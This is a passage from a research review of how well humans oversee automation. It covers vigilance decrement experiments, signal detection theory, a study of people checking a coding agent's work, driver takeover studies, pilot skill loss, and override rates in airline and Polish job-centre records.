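Douer and colleagues concluded from the dairy answers that people assign more responsibility to others than to themselves, and wrote that the earlier laboratory study had found the same. The laboratory evidence is weaker than this suggests. In the first experiment, students rated another person higher than themselves, but they rated themselves on how much they had relied on the aid, and the other person on whether a human "remains responsible for the classification process". After putting both sets of ratings on a common scale, Douer and Meyer found them very similar. But rescaling can remove a real difference, so this experiment doesn't show whether people assign more responsibility to others than to themselves.

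Douer and Meyer (2020) studied 30 pairs of students in *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*. One student did the inspection task while the other watched from behind, and both answered the same questions about how much the first student contributed. Overall, performers and observers gave similar ratings. With the accurate aid, observers rated the contribution higher than performers did (3.1 against 2.5 on a seven-point scale). With the weak aid, they rated it slightly lower (4.2 against 4.5).

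The observers thus adjusted too little for the difference between the aids. This could matter for nominal operators, because the observers' ratings were higher when the machine was much better than the person. But the questions were about relying on an aid in a task where nobody got hurt, which is quite different from blaming somebody for an accident.

### When conditions change

*Quantifying Levels of Influence and Causal Responsibility in Dynamic Decision Making Events* (Saad and Meyer, 2023) extends the approach to decisions made while conditions change. Saad and Meyer found that an automated aid has much influence on people only if it is highly sensitive, and that even then it is unlikely to sway someone who is good at the task without it.

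But a person's ability can change, for example through fatigue. Saad and Meyer found that her causal responsibility is sensitive to such changes, an effect they call a "Responsibility Cliff". The dairy's operators work twelve-hour shifts, so a score that is accurate for one of them in the morning may be wrong by the evening.

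## Laboratory experiments on watching for rare failures

In 1943 the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why its airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. The operators were well trained and had good reason to try, but the longer they watched, the more submarines they missed. Mackworth built a simpler version of their job, which he called the Clock Test and published in 1948.

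Shalev describes the task in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*. A six-inch pointer moved around a blank white surface in equal steps, one per second. Occasionally it skipped a step, which the observer had to report. It skipped 12 times in 20 minutes, or about once in every hundred movements. Some observers watched for an hour and others for two.

*Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a National Academies book, describes an early two-hour experiment in which detections fell by about 10 per cent in the first half-hour and then more slowly. Psychologists call this the *vigilance decrement*, a decline over time on watch in how often or how fast a person detects rare signals. In later experiments, the decline was usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15.

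Bainbridge's half-hour limit on effective watching is stricter than the data support. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reproduces detection curves from three laboratories. In one, the share of signals that observers caught fell from about 85% to about 75%. In the other two, observers began at around 70% and were still catching slightly more than half after 80 minutes in one and two hours in the other.

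If the operator is the only safeguard, Bainbridge could fairly reply that someone who catches half the failures isn't watching effectively. But these observers missed between 15% and 33% of the signals even at the start, so replacing the operator every half-hour would solve only part of the problem.

Some experiments find no decline in vigilance, as Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. *The Sustained Attention Paradox* (2025) therefore goes too far in crediting Mackworth with the finding that vigilance "invariably declines". The familiar curve, in which vigilance falls steeply at first and then more slowly, is an average that few individuals follow closely.

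### Three ways to miss a signal

A falling detection rate doesn't show why an observer is missing more faults. *Signal detection theory*, which psychologists began applying to vigilance in the early 1960s, separates her *sensitivity* (written d′), which is how well she can tell a fault from a normal reading, from her *criterion*, which is how sure she has to be before she reports a fault.

Suppose every reading gives an operator some impression that something is wrong. The impression averages 0 for normal readings and 2 for faults. Both follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, so they overlap. Her d′ is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations, which is 2. If she reports a fault whenever the impression is stronger than 1, she catches 84% of the faults. An hour later she catches only 69%, and this could have happened in several ways:

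| What has changed | Faults caught | False alarms on normal readings |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (start of the watch) | 84% | 16% |
| Stricter criterion: she reports only impressions above 1.5 | 69% | 7% |
| Lower sensitivity: faults now average only 1.5 | 69% | 16% |
| Lapses: she isn't looking 18% of the time | 69% | 13% |

The detection rate is the same in the last three rows, so a researcher has to look at the false alarms to tell them apart. The remedies also differ. An operator who has become too strict about what counts as a fault may report more if her employer stops penalising false alarms, but that won't help one who can no longer tell a fault from normal operation. A strict operator may also have noticed the fault and dismissed it, which an investigator could easily mistake for not watching.

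Since 1963, researchers have disagreed about what causes this decline in detection. That year, as Klein and Feltmate recount, Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory attributed it to a stricter criterion for reporting a signal, while Jane Mackworth and M. M. Taylor found that sensitivity fell. A 1995 meta-analysis of 42 studies seemed to favour Mackworth and Taylor, because sensitivity fell in the great majority of the 138 conditions it covered.

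In 2016 Thomson and colleagues objected that observers in many modern experiments raise hardly any false alarms to begin with. If these observers become stricter about what they report, their hits fall but their false alarms can barely fall further, so the usual calculation shows a loss of sensitivity that may not have happened. A 2021 experiment that used a different method found a loss of sensitivity, a stricter criterion and lapses. According to Hemmerich and colleagues, later studies with the same method confirmed only the last two. Klein and Feltmate think it would be wrong to rule out a loss of sensitivity in every setting. Still, much of the decline probably comes from people who have stopped looking or become reluctant to report what they see.

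### Rarity

A reliable machine seldom fails, and people miss more signals when signals are rare. In a 1969 experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, Alan Baddeley and W. P. Colquhoun showed observers a row of six discs every two seconds. The observers had to spot rows in which one disc was slightly larger than the rest. Such rows made up between 2% and 36% of the total, depending on the condition. When these rows were rarer, observers caught a smaller share of them and raised fewer false alarms, as one would expect if rarity had made observers less willing to report a larger disc.

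A. Craig suggested in 1978 that the vigilance decrement is largely an adjustment of this sort. Observers begin by overestimating how common the signals are, then report fewer until their reports roughly match the true rate. He found strong support for this in the results of 30 published studies. If he was right, part of the decline is a sensible response to learning how rare the signals are. Experienced staff already know this, so they might be strict from the start and show hardly any decline during a shift. They could still miss as many failures as the laboratory observers do at the end of a session.

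The rarest signals in the disc experiment, at 2%, were still common by industrial standards. At the dairy described earlier, only about one "tank empty" alert in 4,000 was false, so false alerts there were 80 times rarer.

Observers do worse when more normal events go by each minute. *Vigilance and Target Detection* cites experiments in which this happened even though signals made up the same proportion of events. Observers also do worse when events arrive at irregular intervals, because they can't rest between them.

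### Boredom or exhaustion?

The two main families of explanation for the decline, which Hemmerich and colleagues call overload and underload theories, nearly contradict each other. According to overload theories, watching is hard work that uses up limited mental resources faster than the observer can restore them. In support of this, several experiments found a steeper decline when the task was harder, and lack of sleep also makes the decline worse. According to underload theories, the job is too dull to hold anyone's attention, so the observer starts to daydream. Observers do report more wandering thoughts as a session goes on, and some perform better when the experimenter makes the task more varied or adds a second task.

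Each theory could be right at a different level of difficulty. In a 2022 experiment, Luna and colleagues found a marked decline under low and high mental load, but none under intermediate load. Some of the same researchers failed to reproduce this pattern in 2024.

Another possibility is that no mental resource runs out. In the *opportunity-cost model*, people unconsciously weigh the benefit of carrying on against the more rewarding things they could be doing. One of Mackworth's conditions seems to fit this model. As Shalev describes it, observers watched the clock for two hours while also waiting for instructions by telephone. Waiting for the call made them worse overall. The only message came after an hour and encouraged them to try harder, and their detections rose sharply. If they had simply run out of a mental resource, the call shouldn't have restored it.

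This doesn't refute overload theories, though. Hemmerich and colleagues also describe a proposal that the brain keeps an energy reserve and draws on it only when a task seems worth the effort. If so, the call might have released the reserve. Klein and Feltmate expect each explanation to be partly true, to a degree that varies with the situation.

The dispute has practical consequences, because managers will give operators more to do if they believe the underload theory and less if they believe the overload theory. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reviews experiments on complex displays, but they offer little guidance. In a 1963 study, observers monitored three displays at once, and their performance declined from the first signal. In a series of experiments from the same decade, observers monitored between 6 and 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline, although their performance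 was far from perfect throughout.

### Breaks, feedback and test signals

Breaks work well. Mackworth's observers recovered fully when they rested for half an hour after their first half-hour of watching. Much shorter breaks may be enough, since Klein and Feltmate cite a 1958 experiment in which a 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced the decline. But a break can only return observers to their starting level, when they were already missing some signals.

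Telling observers how they are doing can also reduce or eliminate the decline. This is easy in a laboratory, where the experimenter knows when each signal appeared. In a control room, often nobody knows that the operator has missed something until it causes trouble.

Artificial test signals would avoid this problem, because a supervisor who inserts a fake fault knows the right answer. They would also make signals more frequent. *Vigilance and Target Detection* cites several studies in which people who had trained with frequent signals did better afterwards, whether signals were then common or rare. However, test signals would probably also cause more false alarms, because an operator who expects more faults is likely to report more of them, including some that aren't there. Bainbridge's worry that staged failures would destroy trust applies less where the operator inspects products, since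 a fake flaw in a batch of parts doesn't require the machine to fail.

Urging observers to try harder has had mixed results. In another of Mackworth's conditions, a second display showed observers an aircraft supposedly entering a danger zone, and he told them to be on high alert and expect more signals. This made no difference. The telephone message did help, but it both interrupted and encouraged the observers, so we can't tell which effect was responsible. Hemmerich and colleagues report that rewards improve performance only briefly.

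Changing what the operator has to detect may be more useful. Broadbent reviewed the research in 1971 and concluded that detections don't decline if the signal stays visible. Brief signals are easier to miss, and lengthening them helps up to about four seconds. Making signals stronger halfway through a session raised detections for the rest of it. It is much easier for an employer to keep a warning light on until somebody responds than to keep people alert for twelve hours.

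### Checking the work of a coding agent

An observer at Mackworth's clock had one chance to see each skip, whereas people who oversee AI agents can often examine the agent's work on the screen for as long as they like. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied 36 people who each used a coding agent to complete six short programming tasks. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it contained an error that made the automatic checks fail, and in two it contained a silent defect, meaning that the code was wrong but passed the checks. The participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions.

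Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of the 71 tasks with usable results (39%). In 65 of the 71, they did some checking of their own beyond the automatic checks, but this often meant rerunning the example they had been given or asking the agent to check its own work.

One task was to keep a running total of a customer's charges, but the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not expose the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero.

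Participants produced evidence that could have exposed the defect in 35 tasks, about half. In five of these they didn't realise what the evidence meant, and in four more they recognised the defect but failed to fix it. In the other 34 of the 43 failures they never produced such evidence. They had relied on the automatic checks alone in only six of those 34.

Most of these people did something that looked like oversight but couldn't have revealed the error, which is a different failure from lapsed attention. A rest break wouldn't have led anyone to try a refund. Rarity is also a poor explanation, because two-thirds of the agent's initial solutions were faulty. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that software could flag requirements nobody has tested yet, though they didn't try this.

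Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks they got wrong, so their confidence was little help in identifying mistakes. Those who caught the defect spent nearly twice as long on the task (10.8 minutes against 5.8) and a larger share of that time not typing (62% against 43%), perhaps because they were reading and thinking. An employer who judged oversight by counting clicks and keystrokes might therefore reward people who miss defects.

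After three tasks, the participants saw how their solutions had done. In the second round they fixed 51% of the silent defects, up from 28%. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but they were better at recognising a defect when they had evidence of it. The feedback may have helped, but they had also practised more by then.

A visible failure may make people more careful for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from just six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. It is consistent with *complacency*, in which people check a machine less because it has been reliable. In an interview before the experiment, one regular user of AI told the researchers, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

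By the five questions about real control, these overseers had time, working tools and complete freedom to reject the code, but many lacked knowledge of what was wrong and the skill to find out. The six beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and the seven advanced programmers fixed 57%, though these groups are small. Success ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so the overall rate of 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. The tasks were short and nothing was at stake, and one participant admitted to making less effort for that reason.

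### Trained staff at work

The psychologist Peter Hancock has argued that the vigilance decrement is largely a product of the laboratory, where an experimenter makes people watch something they have no reason to care about. Hemmerich and colleagues reply that it also occurs in more realistic settings. Studies of automated driving have consistently found that drivers get worse at detecting critical events over time, and studies of surveillance and military monitoring have found similar results.

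On the other hand, they cite a 2015 study in which the sensitivity of people reading mammograms for signs of cancer didn't fall with time. They suggest that the high stakes may explain this, but the stakes were also high for the radar operators whose failures started this research. Another difference is that a mammogram reader has to decide on every image, whereas a radar operator could spend most of a flight waiting.

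Many control-room operators do less of this waiting because alarms detect many problems for them. Observers in the Clock Test had no alarm and had to notice each signal themselves. The results therefore apply most directly to failures that alarms don't catch, such as a slow drift or a faulty sensor. They don't show how well an experienced operator will interpret an alarm, or choose between twenty that sound at once.

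Operators' other duties make the results even harder to apply. A phone call or a walk to inspect a valve may refresh an operator, as interruptions refreshed the laboratory observers, but it also takes her away from the screen, and the fault may appear while she is gone. A two-hour session with a signal every few minutes can't show which effect is larger over months of twelve-hour shifts in which almost nothing fails.

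The people in the clock and disc experiments also only had to report what they saw. A driver who notices that her car has stopped steering still needs time to take back control.

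## Simulator and test-track experiments on taking over control

A *takeover* is the return of control from an automated system to a person. Suppose a driver is reading while her car drives itself along a motorway, and the car sounds an alarm because crashed vehicles are blocking the lane ahead. She has to:

1. notice the alarm
2. look up at the road
3. understand what is in front of her, beside her and behind her
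4. choose whether to brake or change lanes
5. get her hands and feet back to the controls and act
6. steady the car afterwards.

Researchers usually report the *takeover time*, which runs from the alarm (or from the event itself, if there is no alarm) to the driver's first deliberate braking or steering. This measure leaves out the time she needs to steady the car. It also doesn't show whether she understood the situation, because a startled driver can brake before she knows why.

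The amount of warning a driver can expect depends on the kind of automation. Under the industry's standard classification, a *Level 2* car steers and controls its speed, but the driver has to watch the road the whole time. She may get no warning, because she is supposed to notice problems herself. In a *Level 3* car, she may do something else until the car signals her to take over.

### Seconds into metres

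At 120 km/h, a car covers about 33 metres a second. If an alarm sounds five seconds before the car would hit crashed vehicles ahead, they are 167 metres away. Takeover researchers often call these five seconds the time budget, but the driver can't use all of it to decide, because the car needs room to stop.

Hard braking on a dry road slows a car by about 8 m/s every second. The stopping distance is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration, or 33.3²/16, which is 69 metres. She therefore has to start braking within the first 97 metres, which the car covers in 2.9 seconds. With a seven-second warning, she has 4.9 seconds to start braking.

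If the driver brakes half as hard, perhaps because she is worried about the lorry behind her, the five-second warning leaves her only 0.8 seconds before she must start braking. She can wait longer if she swerves instead, but only if the next lane is free, and checking that takes time.

### Fast reactions and good ones

In *Take over!* (2013), Gold, Damböck and colleagues compared five-second and seven-second warnings at this speed in a BMW simulator. They told 32 drivers that the automation was flawless and that they could ignore the road unless it signalled them to take over. The drivers did a visual search task on a tablet. After about 14 minutes, the alarm sounded and the vehicle in front swerved aside to reveal a crash. A separate group drove the same route by hand, with no alarm. After exclusions, Gold and colleagues analysed 28 drivers of the automated car and 13 manual drivers.

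| | 5 s before the crash | 7 s before the crash |
|---|---|---|
| First braking, automated car | 2.1 s | 3.1 s |
| First steering, automated car | 2.3 s | 3.7 s |
| Peak acceleration, automated car | 6.8 m/s² | 5.7 m/s² |
| Peak acceleration, manual driving | 2.9 m/s² | 1.8 m/s² |

Peak acceleration includes braking and sideways forces, and a higher peak means a harsher manoeuvre that brings the tyres closer to losing grip. Drivers with the shorter warning reacted at least a second sooner, but Gold and colleagues judged their reactions generally worse. Three of these drivers came to an unnecessary full stop or swerved onto the hard shoulder.

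The difference in how harshly drivers manoeuvred after the two warnings wasn't statistically significant, so it is weak evidence against the shorter warning. The contrast with manual driving is much clearer. Drivers who had been relying on the automation manoeuvred two to three times as harshly as manual drivers, and even those given seven seconds' warning were harsher than manual drivers given five. The manual groups were very small, though, with eight and five drivers.

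Most drivers who changed lanes after an alarm did not look over their shoulder first. The lane happened to be empty, so Gold and colleagues would have missed the danger to anyone in the blind spot if they had recorded only reaction times and collisions.

In a simulator study summarised by iMotions, a research software company, the automation switched off while people were watching a video. Few drivers coped with the hazard ahead when they had two seconds' warning, but most did with five or eight. Some still failed with the longer warnings, which is a low standard for a car that sells in large numbers.

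### Handovers without an emergency

Many handovers, such as those before a motorway exit, can be planned and need not be urgent. In *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) had 26 drivers take back control in a simulator under no time pressure, after either monitoring the car or reading a newspaper. Drivers were slower after reading, and their times varied more.

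Drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over control, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). At the simulated 70 mph, the fastest driver took over within 60 metres, and the slowest travelled about 800. The requests to take over came after only 30 to 45 seconds of normal driving, so the drivers had little time to become absorbed in their newspapers.

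The slowest driver might have been much quicker in an emergency. Eriksson argued that designers shouldn't apply the seven seconds used in some emergency studies to routine handovers. Drivers who feel rushed may swerve or brake harshly when there is no danger.

### What lengthens a takeover

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with a total of 4,556 participants. The studies reported 520 average takeover times for different groups and conditions. These averages had a mean of 2.72 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds. They ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, but the longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

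Zhang and colleagues also looked at experiments that compared two conditions directly:

| Difference between the conditions | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device in the hand | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic nearby | +0.49 s |
| Hands-free visual task | +0.29 s |
| Driver could anticipate the request | −0.54 s |
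| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Sound added to a visual alert, or used instead | −1.41 s |

The results for closed eyes, traffic, anticipation and sound each come from five or fewer studies. They found no consistent effect of age.

Drivers take longer to take over when they have more time, so 2.72 seconds isn't a fixed human limit. They use some of the extra time to check their mirrors or adjust their seat. Zhang and colleagues therefore think a low average shouldn't necessarily be a design target, since it may only show that drivers were in a hurry.

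The size of the handheld effect suggests that physical movement takes up a large part of the takeover time. A driver holding a phone has to put it down before she can steer. Designers who focus on getting her attention may be working on the shorter part of the delay.

### The slowest drivers

An average reaction time can hide the drivers who are most likely to crash. In a hypothetical example, two cars each give seven seconds' warning at 120 km/h, so drivers have 4.9 seconds to start braking. Every driver of the first car reacts in exactly 3 seconds. In the second car, 95% of drivers react in 2.5 seconds and the other 5% take 12.5. The average is 3 seconds for both cars, but the slowest 5% in the second car react too late.

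These figures are invented, but Zhang and colleagues make the same point about real ones. Groups with longer averages also tended to have a wider spread, so the average gives some indication of how slow the slower drivers are. But the slowest one in 100,000 may well be asleep, and the average can't be used to work out how long that driver would take.

Published average takeover times are probably also too short, because participants who never react have no takeover time and are left out of the average. The mean can therefore be short even when some drivers crashed without touching the controls.

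### Watching the road and still crashing

In most of the experiments described so far, the car prompted the driver to take over, but a Level 2 car may not detect that it needs help. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues tested what supervising drivers do in that case in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018). Their 106 participants were Volvo employees who did not work on automated driving or as test drivers. Each sat in a Volvo that steered itself and followed another car around a test track at up to 70 km/h.

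After 30 minutes, the car in front swerved around an obstacle, either an inflatable car or a full rubbish bag, leaving the Volvo about three seconds from hitting it. This is much like the 2016 Tesla crash described at the start, in which the car ahead swerved around a parked van.

In the first experiment, Victor and colleagues simply told 30 drivers to supervise the car, which braked for the obstacle by itself. Eleven drivers looked away from the road for more than eight seconds at a stretch. One looked at the centre of the steering wheel for nearly 40 seconds, and another was asleep when the obstacle appeared.

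The next 16 drivers read a short manual about the car's limitations, and the car warned them when they looked away for too long. Halfway through the drive, the car drifted into the next lane, and six of the 16 did nothing. Fifteen minutes later, the car in front swerved around the rubbish bag. This time the Volvo didn't brake, and five drivers hit the bag.

For the last 60 drivers, Victor and colleagues added half an hour of training. It explained that the car would not detect objects on the road, and taught drivers to brake or steer around them. Half of these drivers also got reminders to keep their hands on the wheel. Nine of the 30 drivers who got reminders crashed, as did seven of the 30 who didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

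Of the 76 drivers whose car didn't brake, 21 (28%) hit the obstacle. The reminders got people to watch the road and, where required, hold the wheel, but had much less effect on whether they acted.

Victor and colleagues explain this as a mistaken expectation. The driver sees the obstacle but believes the car will deal with it, so she waits. In the second experiment, all five drivers who crashed had their eyes on the road throughout the last five seconds. Across the second and third experiments, those who crashed rated their trust in the car at 6.2 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.8 for those who didn't. Eleven of the 16 who crashed in the third experiment said they had realised too late that they needed to intervene.

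A car doing 70 km/h needs about 24 metres to stop under hard braking, so a driver who first recognises the danger when the car ahead swerves has 1.8 seconds to start braking. In the first experiment, the Volvo began braking two seconds before impact. A driver who waited until then to see whether it would brake would have had 0.8 seconds left to start braking herself.

Inattention did play some part. In the third experiment, 38% of the drivers who crashed looked away at some moment in the last five seconds, compared with 7% of those who avoided the obstacle. But ten of the 16 drivers who crashed watched the road for all five seconds. The trust ratings are weaker evidence, because drivers gave them after the event and may have been trying to explain why they had done nothing.

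The test track may have encouraged people to wait. A safety driver was on board, and some participants said that hitting the target probably wouldn't have been dangerous. Two of the five who hit the bag in the second experiment had decided not to intervene. Victor and colleagues had no group that drove by hand, so we don't know how many people would have run over a rubbish bag anyway. But in the third experiment, drivers hit the inflatable car as often as the bag, eight times out of 30 each.

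Judged by the five questions about real control, most of these drivers had working brakes, the skill to use them and complete freedom to intervene, but they didn't know that the car would not react. A sensor that checks for hands on the wheel can't detect whether a driver knows this, so a manufacturer that relies on one may end up with drivers who only appear to be in charge.

### Which flying skills fade

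The drivers in these experiments still knew how to drive, but pilots who spend most of a flight supervising the autopilot could lose the skills they need when it switches off. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested pilots, 16 of them according to the Flight Safety Foundation, in a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation switched off. They counted the tasks in which a pilot strayed significantly from the intended speed, altitude or course.

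The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft reasonably well. *Use It or Lose It* (Werfelman, 2015) reports that they had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display. Casner told Inside Science that building and updating a mental picture of the flight is "flat-out intellectual work".

Bainbridge expected operators to lose both physical skill and knowledge of the process. These results suggest that the physical skill lasts longer, at least in people who once learned it well. If so, some refresher training may practise the wrong thing. For example, a pilot who switches off the autopilot but follows the computer's steering instructions practises the physical skill, while the computer still calculates where the aircraft should go.

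A simulator session measures only how well a pilot flies at the time, so this study can't show how much skill each pilot had lost or how quickly. Sixteen pilots are also too few to show how common serious loss is.

Surprise is a separate difficulty, because a pilot who practises failures in a simulator knows that something will fail. The driving studies give some idea of how much that knowledge helps. Drivers took over one second faster the second time, and about half a second faster when they could anticipate the request. In 92 of the 129 studies that Zhang and colleagues collected, the same people went through several conditions, so many of the recorded takeovers were no longer surprises.

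### When more automation makes recovery harder

More automation might improve normal operation but leave the operator less able to cope with a failure. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2013) tested this by combining 18 experiments from process control, aviation and other supervisory work. It compared systems by their *degree of automation*, which rises when a machine does more within one stage of a task or takes on a later stage. In an example from *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, an alarm that names the specific problem has a higher degree of automation than a general alarm, and one that also recommends a response has a higher degree still.

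As the degree of automation rose, routine performance improved, but operators became less aware of what was happening and did worse when the automation failed. These findings support Bainbridge's argument and draw on a wider range of experiments than the driving studies do.

Less automation isn't necessarily safer. Suppose a more automated plant prevents 50 minor incidents a year but makes its operators mishandle one extra failure every ten years. Most people would accept that if the failure damaged a pump, but few would if it caused an explosion. The people in charge of staffing see 50 fewer incidents every year, but may go a decade without seeing the extra mishandled failure.

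Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such experiments can predict how people will perform in complex workplaces. They argue that simple and complex systems differ in kind, and that complex ones behave in essentially unpredictable ways. They would rather study complex settings directly and derive design principles from those. Their argument is a good reason not to apply the size of a laboratory effect to a real control room, but a weaker reason to ignore its direction, especially when drivers, who do a quite different job, show a similar effect.

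### Recent studies and better designs

Driving research still finds late reactions under partial automation. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (2026) compared manual and partially automated driving in a simulator, by day and after dark. When a hazard developed, drivers supervising the automation made their first relevant manoeuvre later than manual drivers, most of whom acted early, and came closer in time to a collision. There was only one difference in how soon drivers first looked at a hazard, and it may be a statistical fluke. The delay therefore seems to occur after drivers have looked at the hazard, as it mostly did on the Volvo track.

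The effect of partial automation on drivers' mental workload is less certain. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload*, note that some earlier studies found an unsuitable level of workload, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving.

Several changes should make takeovers easier. The comparisons by Zhang and colleagues favour alerts that drivers can hear or feel, because a driver who is reading can miss a dashboard light. Zhang and colleagues would also ban handheld devices wherever an urgent takeover is possible, and put films or messages on a mounted display instead. They expect only small further gains from new kinds of alert, and would rather train drivers and give them more time with longer-range sensors or messages between vehicles.

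Alerts that indicated where the hazard was didn't make drivers react faster. They could still help a driver choose the right response, but the meta-analysis covered only how quickly drivers took over.

None of this helps if the car doesn't detect the problem. Victor and colleagues see two solutions for that case. Manufacturers can build a car that doesn't depend on the driver at all, or they can make it unmistakable that she is driving and the car is only assisting. A more radical version of the second solution is to swap the roles, so that the person drives while an eye tracker monitors her, and the computer steps in only when she is distracted. This keeps her in practice and gives the computer the dull work of watching for rare lapses.

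### Real danger, long habits and rare events

Only five of the 129 studies in the meta-analysis used a real car. People in a simulator know they can't be hurt, which may make them slower to react than they would be on a road. But they also know that somebody is testing them, and most expect something to happen, which probably makes them quicker. We can't tell which effect is larger, so the exact takeover times are less certain than, for example, the finding that a handheld phone lengthens them.

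Habit is harder to reproduce. Half an hour of good driving by the car was enough to convince some of the Volvo drivers that it would avoid an obstacle, even though a trainer had told them it wouldn't. An owner may use the same system on her commute for two years without a serious error. She might learn its weaknesses and become a better supervisor, or she might stop expecting it to have any. Researchers can't tell from a single session which will happen.

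Almost no experiment is large enough to detect very rare failures. If each of the 4,556 participants had taken over once and succeeded, the true failure rate could still be as high as about one in 1,500, at 95% confidence. At that rate, if a million drivers each had to take over once a year, more than 600 would fail each year.

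## Field records of how often overseers change the outcome

Employers often hold records of thousands or millions of real decisions in which software made a recommendation and an employee accepted or changed it. The easiest figure to calculate from these records is the *override rate*, the share of a machine's outputs that the human overseer changes or rejects.

A low override rate can mean that the machine is seldom wrong, that the reviewers aren't looking, or that they see the mistakes but expect trouble if they disagree. Suppose three benefit offices each run 10,000 applications through the same software, which gets 100 of them wrong. If reviewers in each office change 50 results, all three offices have an override rate of 0.5%.

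| | Changes that were right | Software errors missed | Wrong decisions in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office A | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Office B | 25 | 75 | 100 |
| Office C | 5 | 95 | 140 |

Office A's reviewers halve the number of mistakes. Office B's make no difference overall, and Office C would do better without reviewers, because they turn 45 correct results into wrong ones.

An auditor could tell these offices apart by rechecking the 50 changed results, but to estimate how many errors the reviewers missed, she would also have to recheck some of the results they accepted. Only about one in 200 of these is wrong in Office A, so a sample of 1,000 would turn up about five errors. Planting errors would be quicker. If a manager slips in 40 applications that she knows the software got wrong, and the reviewers correct 20, they are probably catching about half of the real errors too, provided the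 planted ones are equally hard to spot.

It also helps to know how long reviewers spend on each case and what happens to those who disagree. A reviewer who spends three seconds on a long file can't have read it, while one who loses a bonus whenever she disagrees may have read it, noticed the mistake and kept quiet.

### Airline crews on ordinary flights

In a Line Operations Safety Audit, an observer sits in the cockpit on normal flights and records what the crew has to deal with. The *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013), by a US working group of regulators, manufacturers, airlines and researchers, drew on these observations. It found that crews completed only one flight in ten as they had originally entered it into the flight computer. Equipment malfunctions posed a threat on 20% of normal flights, and bad weather on almost 60%.

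The pilots therefore change what the machine does on about nine flights in ten, but this isn't a 90% override rate in the sense used above. Crews reprogram the computer for many reasons, such as a new instruction from air traffic control or a storm on the route, and the original plan may have been good when they entered it. In Sheridan and Hennessy's terms, much of this is planning and instructing rather than intervening.

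Part of a pilot's work is correcting the automation. The working group notes that some of the holding patterns stored in flight computers are wrong and that pilots are expected to check them. In a more serious case, on a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 in 2005, a software fault let the autopilot and the main flight computer use readings from a sensor already known to be faulty. The aircraft's documentation gave no specific instructions for the upset that followed, so the crew had to rely on their own knowledge and skill.

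We can't tell from these figures how many flights would have ended badly without the pilots. Most malfunctions don't lead to an accident or incident. Malfunctions featured in over half of the major incidents the group reviewed but only 15% of the accidents. That difference can't by itself show that crews usually rescue the aircraft, because the group describes those major incidents as cases in which the pilots had succeeded. The comparison therefore partly reflects how the group sorted them. The group also complains that hardly anyone collects data on what pilots do right.

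According to the accident reports, pilots had too much confidence in the automation in roughly a quarter of the accidents, and some were reluctant to intervene. Some pilots explained that they lacked confidence in their own flying. Some airlines also direct crews to use the automation rather than fly by hand, so a pilot may be free to take over but have little encouragement to do so.

The observers' records of unstable approaches show why it matters to know the result of both choices. An approach is unstable if, for example, the aircraft is too fast or too high. The crew can go around, which means breaking off the landing to try again, but crews did so in only 3% of cases. Of the unstable approaches, 87% ended in a landing within all limits, and another 10% in a safe landing that exceeded some limit, for instance by touching down slightly long. When crews did go around, they exceeded a limit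 98% of the time. Given these outcomes, the low go-around rate looks less like passivity.

Continuing the approach may still have been the wrong choice, because crashes are rare and a sample of ordinary flights is unlikely to include one. The crews who went around may also have started from worse approaches. But the observers recorded what happened after each choice, and we have no such record for the office decisions below.

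### Job centres in Poland

In 2014, Polish job centres began sorting unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. Local offices had little to offer people in the third profile, who made up around 30% of the unemployed. Software calculated each person's profile from 24 pieces of information, and a clerk could accept or refuse the result, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*. The government originally meant the tool to be advisory. According to some early statistics, clerks overrode its result in just under 1 in 100 cases.

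They probably did not agree with the other 99. In an official evaluation, 44% of local job centres said profiling was useless in their daily work, and 80% said the system should change. An office can find a tool useless even when its results are correct, so these answers don't give an error rate. AlgorithmWatch reports that clerks mostly lacked the time to consider decisions in detail and feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. The rules also made it hard to change a person's category, according to HIIG, a German internet research institute.

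The override rate may also understate how much influence some clerks had. Sixteen of the 24 pieces of information came from an interview in which the clerk matched the person's answers to options on a list. There were 22 options for the main obstacle to returning to work. A clerk who wanted a different profile could perhaps get one by choosing a different option, and the statistics would then count her as agreeing with the software.

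AlgorithmWatch says that staff sometimes adjusted decisions to meet the unemployed person's expectations, but it doesn't report how often. In many areas the computer effectively made the decision, while in others it was only one part of a wider assessment. The national figure of 1% therefore combines offices where clerks may have been in charge in name only with offices where they had a real say. The government later decided to abolish the system by December 2019.

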